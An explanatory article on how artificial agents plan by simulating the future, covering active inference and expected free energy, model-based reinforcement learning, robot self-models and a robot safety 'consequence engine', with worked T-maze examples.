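# Active inference and planning by imagination in artificial agents: choosing actions by simulating oneself, and limiting the cost

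## Choosing an action by simulating the future

An artificial agent that plans by imagination, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses a model of itself and its surroundings to predict what would happen under several courses of action. It scores the predictions and acts on the best one. Many other agents simply react, without planning. Two research traditions build agents that plan this way. Active inference, which grew out of neuroscience, scores a predicted future by how well it fits the agent's preferences and how much the agent would learn from it. Model-based reinforcement learning, which grew out of machine learning and control engineering, scores a predicted future by its reward.

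### One junction, two ways to choose

The simulated wheeled robot in *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* (Matsuda, Hubert and Ikegami, 2014) learned to choose a turn in a T-shaped maze without predicting the outcome of either turn. It drove up the stem and had to turn left or right at the top, where one arm led to a reward and the other to a punishment. A cue at the junction, which the robot could feel with its whiskers, marked the correct side. The robot's neural network strengthened the connection between two of its parts whenever activity in one coincided with a change in the other. Over the trials, this probably formed a path from touch to motors, so that the robot touched the cue and turned.

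Suppose instead that the robot simulates each turn before making it. The *state* is the actual situation, meaning where the robot stands and which arm holds the reward. The robot cannot see the reward from the junction, so it relies on an *observation*, here the touch of the cue on its left side. If the cue marks the correct arm four times in five, and the robot had no earlier reason to favour either side, it should now assign a probability of 0.8 to a reward on the left and 0.2 to a reward on the right. This probability distribution over states that the agent cannot observe directly is its *belief*. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes how an agent updates its belief in two alternating steps. The agent first predicts how its last action changed the state, then uses Bayes' rule to correct the prediction with the new observation.

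To look ahead, the robot needs a *world model*, which describes how states follow from earlier states and actions, and how observations arise from states. In this example, the model includes a slippery floor, on which one turn in ten fails and leaves the robot facing the wall. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "turn left, drive forward". The *horizon* is the number of future steps that the robot simulates, here two. A *rollout* is one simulated course of events under a plan. Some rollouts miss the reward because the wheels slip or the arm holds the punishment. Over many rollouts, "turn left, drive forward" reaches the reward 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and "turn right, drive forward" 18%, so the robot turns left.

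The learned reaction would also have turned left, with far less computation. But if a box now blocks the left arm, or the robot's task is now to find the exit, the reaction will still be to turn left, and only further trials can change it. The simulating robot can choose a new action at once, by correcting its model in the first case or scoring the same rollouts differently in the second. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) presents this as the main attraction of planning for an agent that meets one task after another, since the agent can use the same model of the dynamics with each new reward function.

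Animals at junctions appear to use both methods. The psychologist Edward Tolman watched rats move their heads from one door to the other before choosing, more often early in learning than later. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region with cells that respond to particular places, have since shown "forward sweeps", in which activity runs ahead of the paused animal down the arms of the maze. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, reproduced the pattern in an active inference model, where deliberation comes first and gives way to habit. Hesitation alone is weak evidence of simulation, however, because some of the robots that Matsuda and colleagues built also hesitated at the junction, often at first and less later, without a world model to simulate with.

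### Acting one step, then planning again

The robot could try again after a slip, but the 72% figure does not account for this because a plan fixes every action in advance. A *policy* is a rule that picks each action based on the observations so far, so it can include retries, for example "if you still face the wall, turn again; otherwise drive forward". With three steps available, this policy reaches the reward in 79% of cases.

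Good policies are much harder to find than good plans, because a policy must specify an action for every possible observation. Engineers get much of the benefit with less computation through *receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control. The agent finds the best plan over its horizon, executes only the first action, takes in the new observation, updates its belief and plans again. The horizon stays the same length and moves forward with the agent. At the junction, the robot turns, sees that it still faces the wall, and makes a new plan that begins with another turn. It behaves as if it had a policy, although it computes only plans. The robot still scores each plan as though it would ignore new observations while following it, so the calculation at the junction gives 72% even if the robot goes on to do better.

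The benefit of replanning depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the planner imagines. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated robot arm on sixteen manipulation tasks that take an expert between 16 and 53 steps. Their planner ranked actions by how closely the imagined outcomes matched an image of the finished task. When it imagined five steps ahead without ever observing the real outcome, it succeeded in 23% of episodes, and replanning after every step raised this only to 30%. When it imagined thirty steps ahead, the same change raised success from 36% to 52% but took six times the computation.

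The gap arises because a new observation corrects the robot's estimate of where it is now but doesn't help it compare plans when the goal lies far beyond the last imagined step. At that step, good and bad plans look about equally close to the goal. Alrasheed and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Success with five-step rollouts still fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five.

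Replanning also takes computation, because each round of planning queries a large neural network many times. *AdaReP* (2026), a study of when robots should replan, notes that controllers of this kind typically replan at every step to stop prediction errors from accumulating.

### Two traditions

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, as it acts, and learns to collect as much of it as possible. A model-based agent also learns a world model, and scores a rollout by adding up the rewards the model predicts along the way. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) includes a simple example, PETS, among its comparisons. At every step, PETS samples action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with a group of neural networks, executes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and replans.

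Active inference starts from the free energy principle, introduced by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes living things as systems that keep themselves within a limited range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. On this account, both perception and action serve to avoid surprising observations. "Surprise" here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation. The model also represents what the agent wants as a *preference prior*, a probability distribution that makes desired observations likely. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with reinforcement learning. In active inference, reward is one more observation, and its value depends on the agent rather than the environment.

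*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) separates the principle from the hypothesis that the brain implements it through particular computations. Someone building an artificial agent does not need to decide whether either is true, and can use the equations if they produce good behaviour. The paper, like many others in this literature, uses "policy" for a fixed sequence of actions, which is a plan in the sense above, and "generative model" for the world model.

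Surprise is hard to compute, because the agent would have to add up the probability of its observation over every state that might have caused it. Active inference agents therefore minimise a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and is easier to handle, the *variational free energy*:

F = KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s) ] − E[ log p(o | s) ]

Here q(s) is the agent's current belief about the state s, p(s) is what it expected before the observation o, and p(o | s) is the probability of that observation in each state. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved from the earlier expectation. The second is the log-probability of the observation averaged over the belief, with E denoting the average. Free energy is low when the belief accounts for the observation well and stays close to the earlier expectation. At the junction, a robot that ignores the cue and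 stays at 50–50 has a free energy of 0.92 nats (units of natural logarithm), and so does one that becomes certain the reward is on the left. Free energy reaches its minimum of 0.69 nats at the Bayesian answer of 80–20, where it equals the surprise of the observation. In larger problems the agent usually has to use the best belief of some convenient form, and lowering free energy is then approximate Bayesian inference.

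The formula needs an actual observation in place of o. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) make this the main difference between variational free energy, which concerns observations the agent already has, and the score for future behaviour. The robot can use variational free energy to work out what to believe when it touches the cue, but not which way to turn, because it has not yet observed anything from either arm. To choose a turn, it needs a second score, the expected free energy, which averages over the observations that a plan might bring.

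Reinforcement learning has a longer practical record with learned models than active inference does. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) applies active inference to navigation on a real mobile robot, and reports that most earlier experiments of this kind were run only in simulation. Nuijten and de Vries write that planners based on expected free energy had explored only in models whose structure their designers supplied. Their own agent learned its model from scratch, and by its tenth episode it kept a simulated pendulum upright in 75% of the steps.

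### Simulating now or simulating beforehand

The robot at the junction ran its rollouts when it had to choose. It could instead have simulated thousands of trips from every part of the maze the night before, while it recharged, and used them to adjust a policy, much as real trips would have done. In the morning it would touch the cue and turn without simulating anything, and an onlooker could not tell it from a robot that had learned by trial and error.

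Alver and Precup (2022) define the two styles of planning in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Decision-time planning* computes a single action for the current state; the agent usually discards the intermediate results and starts again at the next state. Background planning, or *training in imagination*, uses simulated experience to improve a stored policy or a stored estimate of how good each action is, across many states and well before the agent meets them. Training on a model goes back at least to the Dyna programs. Sutton described these in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* as learning alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. Among later systems, Dreamer trains its policy in imagination, while MuZero searches when it must choose an action.

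The two styles of planning do their computation at different times. An agent that trains in imagination, known as background planning, acts quickly, but it computes in advance for many states that it may never visit, and its policy becomes outdated when the world changes. A decision-time planner focuses on the current state and has to compute again at every step. Alver and Precup compared the two in settings that call for fast responses. Background planning did better in the classical versions, which store values in tables, while decision-time planning did as well or better in the modern versions, which use neural networks. They attribute the modern result partly to decision-time planning's ability to keep improving a policy while the agent is using it, and partly to its updating stored values from real experience only.

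Simulation can also improve a policy that acts directly. Alrasheed and colleagues took a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Acting alone, it succeeded in 65% of episodes. When the policy proposed eight action sequences and a planner used a world model to simulate them and pick one, success rose to 77%. The planner had help from intermediate targets taken from an expert's demonstration. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the planner, since simulation can't help when none of the proposed sequences is good.

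Whichever style an agent uses, its designer has to decide what the simulation must contain and how much simulation is worth running. A map of the maze would not have been enough for the robot, because its chances also depended on its wheels slipping and on its ability to notice the slip and turn again. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a planner that matched or beat the strongest existing methods on navigation, reaching and object-handling tasks using 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest competitor. That planner had learned beforehand how to improve a plan. An agent without such training has to judge, as it plans, whether the next rollout is likely to change its choice.

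## What the agent has to model about itself

An agent's *self-model* is the part of its model that predicts the agent itself. For the robot, this includes its wheels slipping and its choice to turn again after a slip. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) argues for separating the self-model from the model of the surroundings and the task, because a robot's body changes less often than its surroundings and task do. Similarly, a tennis player who takes up badminton has to learn new rules, but already knows how to run and hold a racquet.

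### Four things to predict

A self-model can predict the agent's body, its future actions, its future beliefs or its competence. An agent may be able to predict any one of these without the others, and each missing prediction leads to a different mistake.

A model of the *body* predicts how the agent's parts will move when it sends them a command. If one wheel has worn down but the model still represents both wheels as the same size, the robot will simulate driving straight up the stem of the maze and then scrape along the wall.

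A model of *later actions* predicts what the agent will choose after the first step. Suppose a door near the start of the maze offers a 75% chance of the same reward. A robot that scores only fixed plans compares this with the 72% chance it expects in the maze and takes the door. The maze is the better choice, because the robot can turn again after a slip, which raises its chance there to 79%.

A model of *later beliefs* predicts how the agent's beliefs will change with what it observes. Suppose the cue sits in an alcove off the stem, so the robot has to make a detour to touch it. Before the detour, it gives each arm a probability of one half, and either turn succeeds 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9). If the robot simulates the detour but not the change in its belief, it still expects a 45% chance of success afterwards, so it skips the alcove. Touching the cue would have raised that chance to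 72%.

A model of *competence* predicts how well the agent will perform, or how far it can trust its own predictions. On a freshly waxed floor, the robot's body model may still give a slip rate of one in ten, because the robot has never turned on wax. Relying on that estimate alone, the robot will turn beside a stairwell as readily as on a familiar floor. A competence model could let it detect that the estimate is unreliable, for instance because several learned models disagree, and slow down.

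### Learning one's own body

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape and used the result to walk. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body that might explain the reading. It then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since the outcome would best tell them apart, and carried it out. After 16 rounds it took the most accurate candidate, searched in simulation for a way to move forward, and used it to walk.

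In 30 runs, this procedure found the correct arrangement of parts 13 times. Two versions that chose their movements at random, using about the same amount of computation, found it 7 and 8 times. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot estimated the leg's new length with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions, and developed a new gait to suit the shorter leg.

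The robot had to choose only among flat arrangements of eight limbs, and after the damage it had to adjust only the limbs' sizes, not their arrangement. Even so, more than half of the runs ended with the wrong body plan. The robot could not check its answer directly, but runs in which the candidate self-models agreed more also tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of about 0.43). The researchers therefore used agreement as a rough measure of accuracy when picking the self-model for the walking trials.

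Lipson's group later replaced the explicit simulated body with neural networks that learn from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a network to predict how far a given point in space lies from a robot arm's surface for any setting of the arm's joints. Five depth cameras recorded the real arm in 7,888 random poses, taking about eight seconds per pose. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In simulation, a planner used such a model to reach for 100 targets around a block. It found 95 paths that it predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

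The same model could diagnose a fault. Chen and colleagues unplugged one motor, so that its joint stayed at 90°. The robot searched for the joint angles that would best explain how it now looked and compared them with the angles it had commanded. The estimate for one joint was near 90° whatever the command, which indicated a broken motor. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the estimated angles matched the commands but the robot's shape did not match the model's prediction, which indicated a changed body. Fifty new examples and about eight minutes of training updated the model.

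Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, needed only one ordinary camera to teach a robot arm its own shape. From 10,000 small images of the four-jointed arm in different poses, a network learned which points in space the arm would fill. The arm then traced a spiral, steered around obstacles, and relearned its shape after the researchers fitted a bent link. The arm was easy to see because it was painted and was the only thing moving against a plain background. The team also scored the model on predicted images, because they had no direct measurement of the real arm's three-dimensional shape. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) similarly objects that self-models learned from two-dimensional images can draw the robot in various poses without capturing its full structure. In a room with other moving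 bodies, a robot must also work out which body is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) addresses this by matching the robot's sense of its own joints with what it sees.

The walking robot of Hu, Chen and Lipson comes closest to planning by imagination. It had twelve motors and a camera that faced the ground. Its self-model used the last five frames and a proposed motor command to predict how the body would move and turn. About five times a second, the robot compared the predictions for 100 candidate commands and executed the best one. The researchers then replaced a hind leg with one whose end they had cut in half. The robot kept choosing commands that would have carried its old body straight ahead, and veered to the right. It recovered after about 30 minutes of random movement, which gave it 7,000 steps of new data to learn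 from.

### A robot that simulates itself among others

A body model predicts what a command will do. In a room where others are moving, a robot also has to predict how it will react to them on the way. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built this into what they call a *consequence engine*. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and steers its choices away from dangerous actions. It repeats the following loop every half second:

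1. It sets up a simulation with the current positions of the robot, the other moving bodies and the obstacles.
2. It takes one of the robot's available actions and simulates ten seconds in which the robot carries it out and the others move too.
3. It scores the danger to each of them in that simulation.
4. When it has tried every action, it passes the scores to the controller, which picks one.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a person walking towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

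| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person before the person reaches the hole.

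The team tested the idea with small two-wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 cm across. The trials used a weighted sum instead of the two-part rule. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that each action earned points for bringing the robot closer to its goal and, when another robot was in danger, closer to that robot, and lost points for putting anyone at risk. Alone in the arena, the robot always steered around the hole. In the next trials, a second robot stood in for a person. It could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, and it drove straight towards the hole. Each time, the first robot left its route, cut across the second robot's path so that the second robot turned away, and then continued to its goal.

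The rescuer often failed when it had two robots to save. In 33 runs, it saved at least one of them 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Both robots set off towards the hole from the same distance, so saving one scored no higher than saving the other, and in some runs the rescuer wavered between them until it was too late to save either. Winfield and colleagues attributed the successes to noise. When one robot happened to start slightly earlier, the engine detected the danger to that robot first and the rescuer committed to saving it.

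Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that software could check every possible course of events in a small grid world. Their version ranks people above robots and discards any action that is worse for a person than the alternatives. They proved that a person never fell into the hole if the robot knew the person was in danger and could reach them safely. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof covers only this simplified world, in which each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step, so it doesn't show how accurate a real robot's predictions would be.

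*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) later tested the engine in a robot crossing a corridor of about two metres while five others wandered through it. When the robot relied only on its short-range sensors, it spent 25.2% of the time within 22 cm of another robot, which counted as danger. With the engine this fell to 2.0%, averaged over 54 runs. The crossing took 31.6 seconds instead of 19.6 because detours lengthened the robot's path from 1.93 to 2.65 metres.

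The engine ran on a separate computer that simulated events about 600 times faster than they happen, so each half-second allowed 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to try 30 actions for ten seconds each. The robot reduced this to about nine simulations per decision by ignoring destinations and other robots outside an area around itself, and by adjusting its horizon for each action between 7.5 and 15 seconds. It lengthened the horizon for the next simulation if the result was safe, and shortened it and simulated again immediately if the result was dangerous. A longer horizon can also make decisions worse, because prediction errors grow with time and almost every action eventually leads to some danger. A robot that looked far enough ahead would find no safe action and stop moving.

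These results depended on unusually good information. A motion-tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the simulation contained the other robots' actual controllers. A robot has no such controller for a person, but it can substitute its own. In *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (Zapata, Pérez and colleagues, 2024), a robot guesses which objects a person might be heading for and simulates the walk with a copy of its own path-following controller. If the simulated person trips over something outside their field of view, the robot simulates its own possible movements until it finds one that removes the danger. Over 167 valid runs in a simulator, it judged the danger correctly 79.6% of the time, and all its errors were false alarms. The person in these runs always walked straight to the couch, so the trials did not test the robot on people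 who change their minds.

### Arbitrary sequences and simulated simulators

Some planners fit the definition of a self-model only in part. PETS, the planner that samples action sequences, has a body model of a sort. Its networks learn how one particular machine responds to commands, though they do not separate the machine from its surroundings. But PETS does not predict which actions the agent would take in later states, because it fixes every action in a sequence before the simulation starts.

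In PETS, the simulated agent's second action comes from the sequence under test, whereas in the consequence engine it comes partly from the simulated situation. The engine fixes the destination, but if another robot comes close on the way, the simulated robot turns aside just as the real one would. Winfield and Blackmore (2021) explain in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* that the simulation contains an exact copy of the robot's controller.

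However, the copy leaves out the engine, so it doesn't reproduce all of the real robot's behavior. A faithful simulation would have to include a robot that stops every half second to run its own simulations. Ten simulated seconds contain 20 such decisions, each with 30 actions to try, so each simulation would contain 600 others. The 30 simulations that now take half a second would require another 18,000, and the robot would need about five minutes to make one decision. If the robots inside those simulations also ran simulations, it would need about 50 hours. Each further level multiplies the time by 600, and a completely faithful simulation would need infinitely many levels.

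The consequence engine stops at the first level. Its simulated robot follows a fixed controller with no memory and pursues a single action to the end, whereas the real robot will choose again half a second later. This error in the self-model probably contributed to the failed rescues. Each simulation of "go to the first robot" showed the rescuer arriving in time. The real rescuer might instead turn towards the second robot at its next decision, and the simulations of the two rescues didn't predict this wavering.

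Two self-simulating robots can cause each other similar trouble. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* reports that nearly all the earlier trials had placed one robot with an internal model among others without one. When two robots with internal models approached each other head-on, they passed smoothly four times out of five, according to Winfield and Blackmore. In the other cases, both stepped aside in the same direction and shuffled back and forth like two people on a pavement before getting past. This was probably because each simulated the other as a simple machine that would hold its course, and so did not predict that it would also step aside.

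A planner can also end the regress with a depth limit, which gives each simulated self a shorter horizon than the one simulating it. With three steps left, the robot at the junction simulates itself choosing with two steps left. That simulated robot considers a choice with one step left, after which there is nothing more to simulate. The number of futures to examine still grows steeply with each step added to the horizon. The depth limit also introduces a smaller error of its own when the agent replans with a receding horizon, because one step from now the real robot will again look three steps ahead, not two, and may choose differently from the robot it simulated.

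### The self-model and the felt self

Roboticists often describe this work in terms of consciousness. Hu, Lin and Lipson compare their robot arm to a person in front of a mirror, and Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, presents internal simulation as a route to "functional self-awareness". In this functional sense, a self-model is whatever part of the agent predicts the agent itself, whether or not the agent has any experience.

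Jakub Limanowski and Karl Friston distinguish two kinds of self-modelling within active inference. *Computational* self-modelling includes working out which states of the world one can control, and every agent that plans by active inference does this. *Phenomenal* self-modelling means constructing a conscious model of oneself as a whole, as someone who acts and who remains the same person over time. The two usually occur together in people, but apparently not always. Some people report that their sense of self disappeared during intoxication or psychosis, although they still controlled at least part of their behaviour. Limanowski and Friston suggest that the brain may then give less weight to evidence about itself. They doubt that planning less far ahead could explain these reports on its own, because they would expect that to dull consciousness in general.

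A similar regress arises for conscious experience. In *The emergence of subjective temporality*, Bellingrath (2024) argues that a system can examine one of its own inferences only through another at a higher level, so it can never examine the highest one. Bellingrath quotes Friston, Thornton and Clark, who write that conceiving of what it is like to be oneself would take "the number of recursions I can physically entertain, plus one".

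Limanowski and Friston also connect consciousness with how far ahead a system can represent the results of its actions. If they are right, a robot's planning horizon might affect whether it is conscious as well as how well it performs. The robot experiments cannot settle this, because they measured collisions, distances and prediction errors, and a robot could do well on all three whether or not it felt anything.

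## How expected free energy scores a plan

The robot that skipped the alcove did not predict how touching the cue would change its belief, so the detour looked worthless. Active inference agents include the expected change in belief in a plan's score, called the *expected free energy*. The score is lower, and the plan better, when the agent expects to observe what it prefers and to learn a lot from what it observes.

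### Preferences as probabilities

Preferences enter the score through the preference prior, p\*(o). Designers usually specify its log-probabilities, or log-preferences. If two log-preferences differ by three nats, one observation is about 20 times as probable as the other under the prior (e³ ≈ 20). Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) call this a strong preference in *Sophisticated Inference*. Sajid and colleagues point out that only the differences matter, because adding the same constant to every log-preference leaves the normalised probabilities unchanged.

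The shape of the prior also determines how an agent balances learning and pursuing goals. According to *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025), an agent prioritizes gathering information when its prior is nearly flat and reaching its preferred outcomes when the prior is sharply peaked.

### One score in two forms

The first form of the expected free energy of a plan π is *risk* plus *ambiguity*:

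G(π) = KL[ q(o | π) ‖ p\*(o) ] + E[ H[ p(o | s) ] ]

Here q(o | π) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe if it follows the plan. Risk measures how far this prediction is from the preference prior. H is entropy, the uncertainty in a probability distribution, so ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity because what the agent sees then depends more clearly on what is there.

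The second form is minus the expected log-preference, minus the information gain:

G(π) = − E[ log p\*(o) ] − E[ KL[ q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ] ]

The information gain measures how far the agent expects an observation to move its belief about the state, from q(s | π) before the observation to q(s | o, π) after it. Many papers call the expected log-preference "pragmatic" or "extrinsic" value and the information gain "epistemic" or "intrinsic" value.

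The two forms are equal. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) gives the algebra in three steps. All averages are over the states and observations that the agent predicts under the plan.

1. Writing out the first form gives G = E[ log q(o | π) ] − E[ log p\*(o) ] − E[ log p(o | s) ].
2. Regrouping gives G = − E[ log p\*(o) ] − E[ log p(o | s) − log q(o | π) ].
3. By Bayes' rule, p(o | s) / q(o | π) equals q(s | o, π) / q(s | π). The last average is therefore E[ log q(s | o, π) − log q(s | π) ], which is the information gain.

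The third step assumes that the agent's simulated beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly. If the beliefs are approximate, the two forms agree only approximately, as *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* notes. Some agents have preferences over states instead of observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) shows that risk over states plus ambiguity is never lower than the score defined here and can be higher. The next section covers the dispute over whether agents should minimise this formula at all.

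The information gain affects a choice only if some plans lead to more informative observations than others. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) compares two agents in a maze with a cue. The first agent's model had the same sensor noise everywhere, so every action had the same information gain. It went to the arm it already favoured and stayed there. The second agent's model had noise that varied with position. It read the cue, learned that the reward was on the other side, and crossed the maze.

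To score a plan of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. Nuijten and de Vries (*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, 2026) stress that this total leaves out how the agent would change its later actions depending on what it observes.

### When the model itself is uncertain

So far the agent knows how observations depend on states and is unsure only about the state. If it also has to learn those probabilities, the score includes a third term, *novelty*:

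G(π) = risk + ambiguity − E[ KL[ q(A | o, s) ‖ q(A) ] ]

A stands for the unknown probabilities p(o | s), and q(A) is the agent's belief about them. Novelty is the information the agent expects to gain about its model. A rat that doesn't know how often a lever gives a reward could gain this information by pressing it.

In the usual implementation, the agent counts how often each observation has occurred in each state. Novelty shrinks as these counts grow. For an observation with two possible outcomes, Da Costa and colleagues' approximation of novelty is 1/(2n) nats, where n is the total count for that state. This gives 0.05 nats at a count of 10 and 0.005 at 100. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) includes a similar term for learning how actions change the state.

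### From scores to actions

The agent turns scores into probabilities with a *softmax* function:

P(π) = exp( −γ G(π) ) / Σ exp( −γ G(π′) )

The sum runs over all the plans the agent is considering, so the probabilities add up to one. The *precision* γ controls how strongly the agent favours the plan with the best score. At zero, every plan is equally likely. As precision rises, the probability of choosing the best-scoring plan approaches one (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes precision as the agent's confidence in its beliefs about what to do.

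When plans have several steps, the agent can add up the probabilities of the plans that begin with each action and take the action with the highest total. This can correct for a poor ranking of individual plans. Some of the agents that Torresan and colleagues trained gave certain failing plans a higher probability than successful ones. They still usually moved in the right direction, because the successful plans shared the same few first moves.

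### A worked example

Friston and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze. One upper arm holds a reward and the other a punishment, and each arrangement is equally likely. A cue in the bottom arm correctly indicates the reward's location 95% of the time. The example below keeps these features and adds its own reward probabilities and preferences. The correct arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the wrong arm 10%, and an arm that does not give a reward gives a punishment. The log-preferences are +3 for reward, 0 for either reading of the cue, and −3 for punishment. The rat looks one step ahead and can choose the cue, the left arm or the right arm.

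The expected log-preference is 0 for the cue and for both arms. The cue brings neither reward nor punishment. An arm gives a reward with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and a punishment otherwise, so its expected log-preference is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.

The rat gains more information from reading the cue than from visiting an arm. It starts with a 50–50 belief about where the reward is, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Reading the cue will leave it with a 95–5 belief and an entropy of 0.20 nats, a gain of about 0.49 nats. Visiting an arm will leave it with a 90–10 belief and an entropy of 0.33 nats, a gain of about 0.37.

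Without the constant that normalises the preferences, which is the same for every option, the cue scores −0.49 and each arm −0.37. The first form gives the same ranking. All three options have equal risk, because each has two equally likely outcomes with an average log-preference of 0, but ambiguity is 0.20 for the cue and 0.33 for each arm. The cue leads by about an eighth of a nat in both forms.

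Such a small lead has little effect when precision is low. With γ = 1, the softmax gives the cue a probability of 36% and each arm 32%, so the rat chooses almost at random. Precision would have to rise to about 29 for the rat to choose the cue 95% of the time. Friston and colleagues avoided this issue by having their simulated rats always take the most probable action.

Suppose the rat visits the cue, and the cue points left. The left arm now gives a reward with probability 0.86, so its expected log-preference is 2.16, and visiting it would still provide 0.08 nats of information. Its score is −2.24, against +2.08 for the right arm. If a second look at the cue would only repeat the first reading, the cue scores 0. The rat then goes left with probability 89%, even at a precision of 1.

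The information gain of an arm also depends on how the designer defines the states. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) built a two-step maze with a perfect cue, worth one bit (0.69 nats), for an agent that plans only one step ahead. In their model, entering either arm leads to a single state from which reward or punishment follows by chance. The agent therefore learns nothing about the state from the outcome, and the arms offer no information gain.

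### Changing one number at a time

Each row below changes one feature of the example and keeps the rest. The last column gives the probability of choosing the cue at a precision of 1.

| Change | Score of cue | Score of each arm | Chance of choosing cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.49 | −0.37 | 36% |
| Correct arm always pays, wrong arm never | −0.49 | −0.69 | 29% |
| Both arms pay half the time | −0.49 | 0 | 45% |
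| Log-preferences doubled to +6 and −6 | −0.49 | −0.37 | 36% |
| Only the punishment doubled, to −6 | −0.49 | +1.13 | 72% |

When the arms are fully reliable, one visit shows where the reward is, so an arm gives the rat more information than the cue does. Entering an arm at once then scores best, but half the time it brings the punishment. If the rat cannot leave the arm, it cannot use the information, yet the one-step score still counts it in full. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* reports a similar problem in agents with a perfect cue. As the arms approached full reliability, they became as informative as the cue, and the agents sometimes entered the wrong arm and could not get out.

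When both arms give a reward half the time, knowing which is "correct" has no practical use. Visiting the cue nevertheless becomes more likely, because it still provides information and the arms no longer do. The agent in the same study also went to read the cue in this situation.

Doubling both preferences changes nothing here, because reward and punishment are equally likely in each arm and cancel out. The strength of the preferences matters once the rat thinks the reward is more likely to be on one side. If it believes there is a 60% chance that the reward is on the left, the left arm scores −0.84 and the cue −0.48, so the rat should skip the cue. With preferences a tenth as strong, the left arm scores −0.40, and the cue is better again. In the simulation by Friston and colleagues, the reward was always on the left after the first couple of trials. A rat that looked one step ahead stopped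 visiting the cue at the tenth trial.

Preferences can also limit what an agent learns. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid between opposite corners. Agents with a strong preference for a particular square at each step all succeeded from the eighth episode onwards, but they learned less about what their other moves would do. Agents with a preference only for the final corner made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six shortest routes. Among these agents, strong and weak preferences gave similar results, so the intermediate goals probably mattered more than the strength of the preference.

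### Surprise, chance and curiosity

Information gain depends on how much an observation changes the agent's belief, whereas surprise depends only on how improbable the observation was. At the start of the example, each reading of the cue has a probability of one half and therefore a surprise of 0.69 nats. Suppose the maze also contains a lamp that glows red or green with equal probability, regardless of where the reward is. Its colour is just as surprising, but the rat's belief about the reward stays at 50–50, so the information gain is zero. An agent that sought surprise would value the lamp as much as the cue. Confusingly, research on visual search calls information gain "Bayesian surprise".

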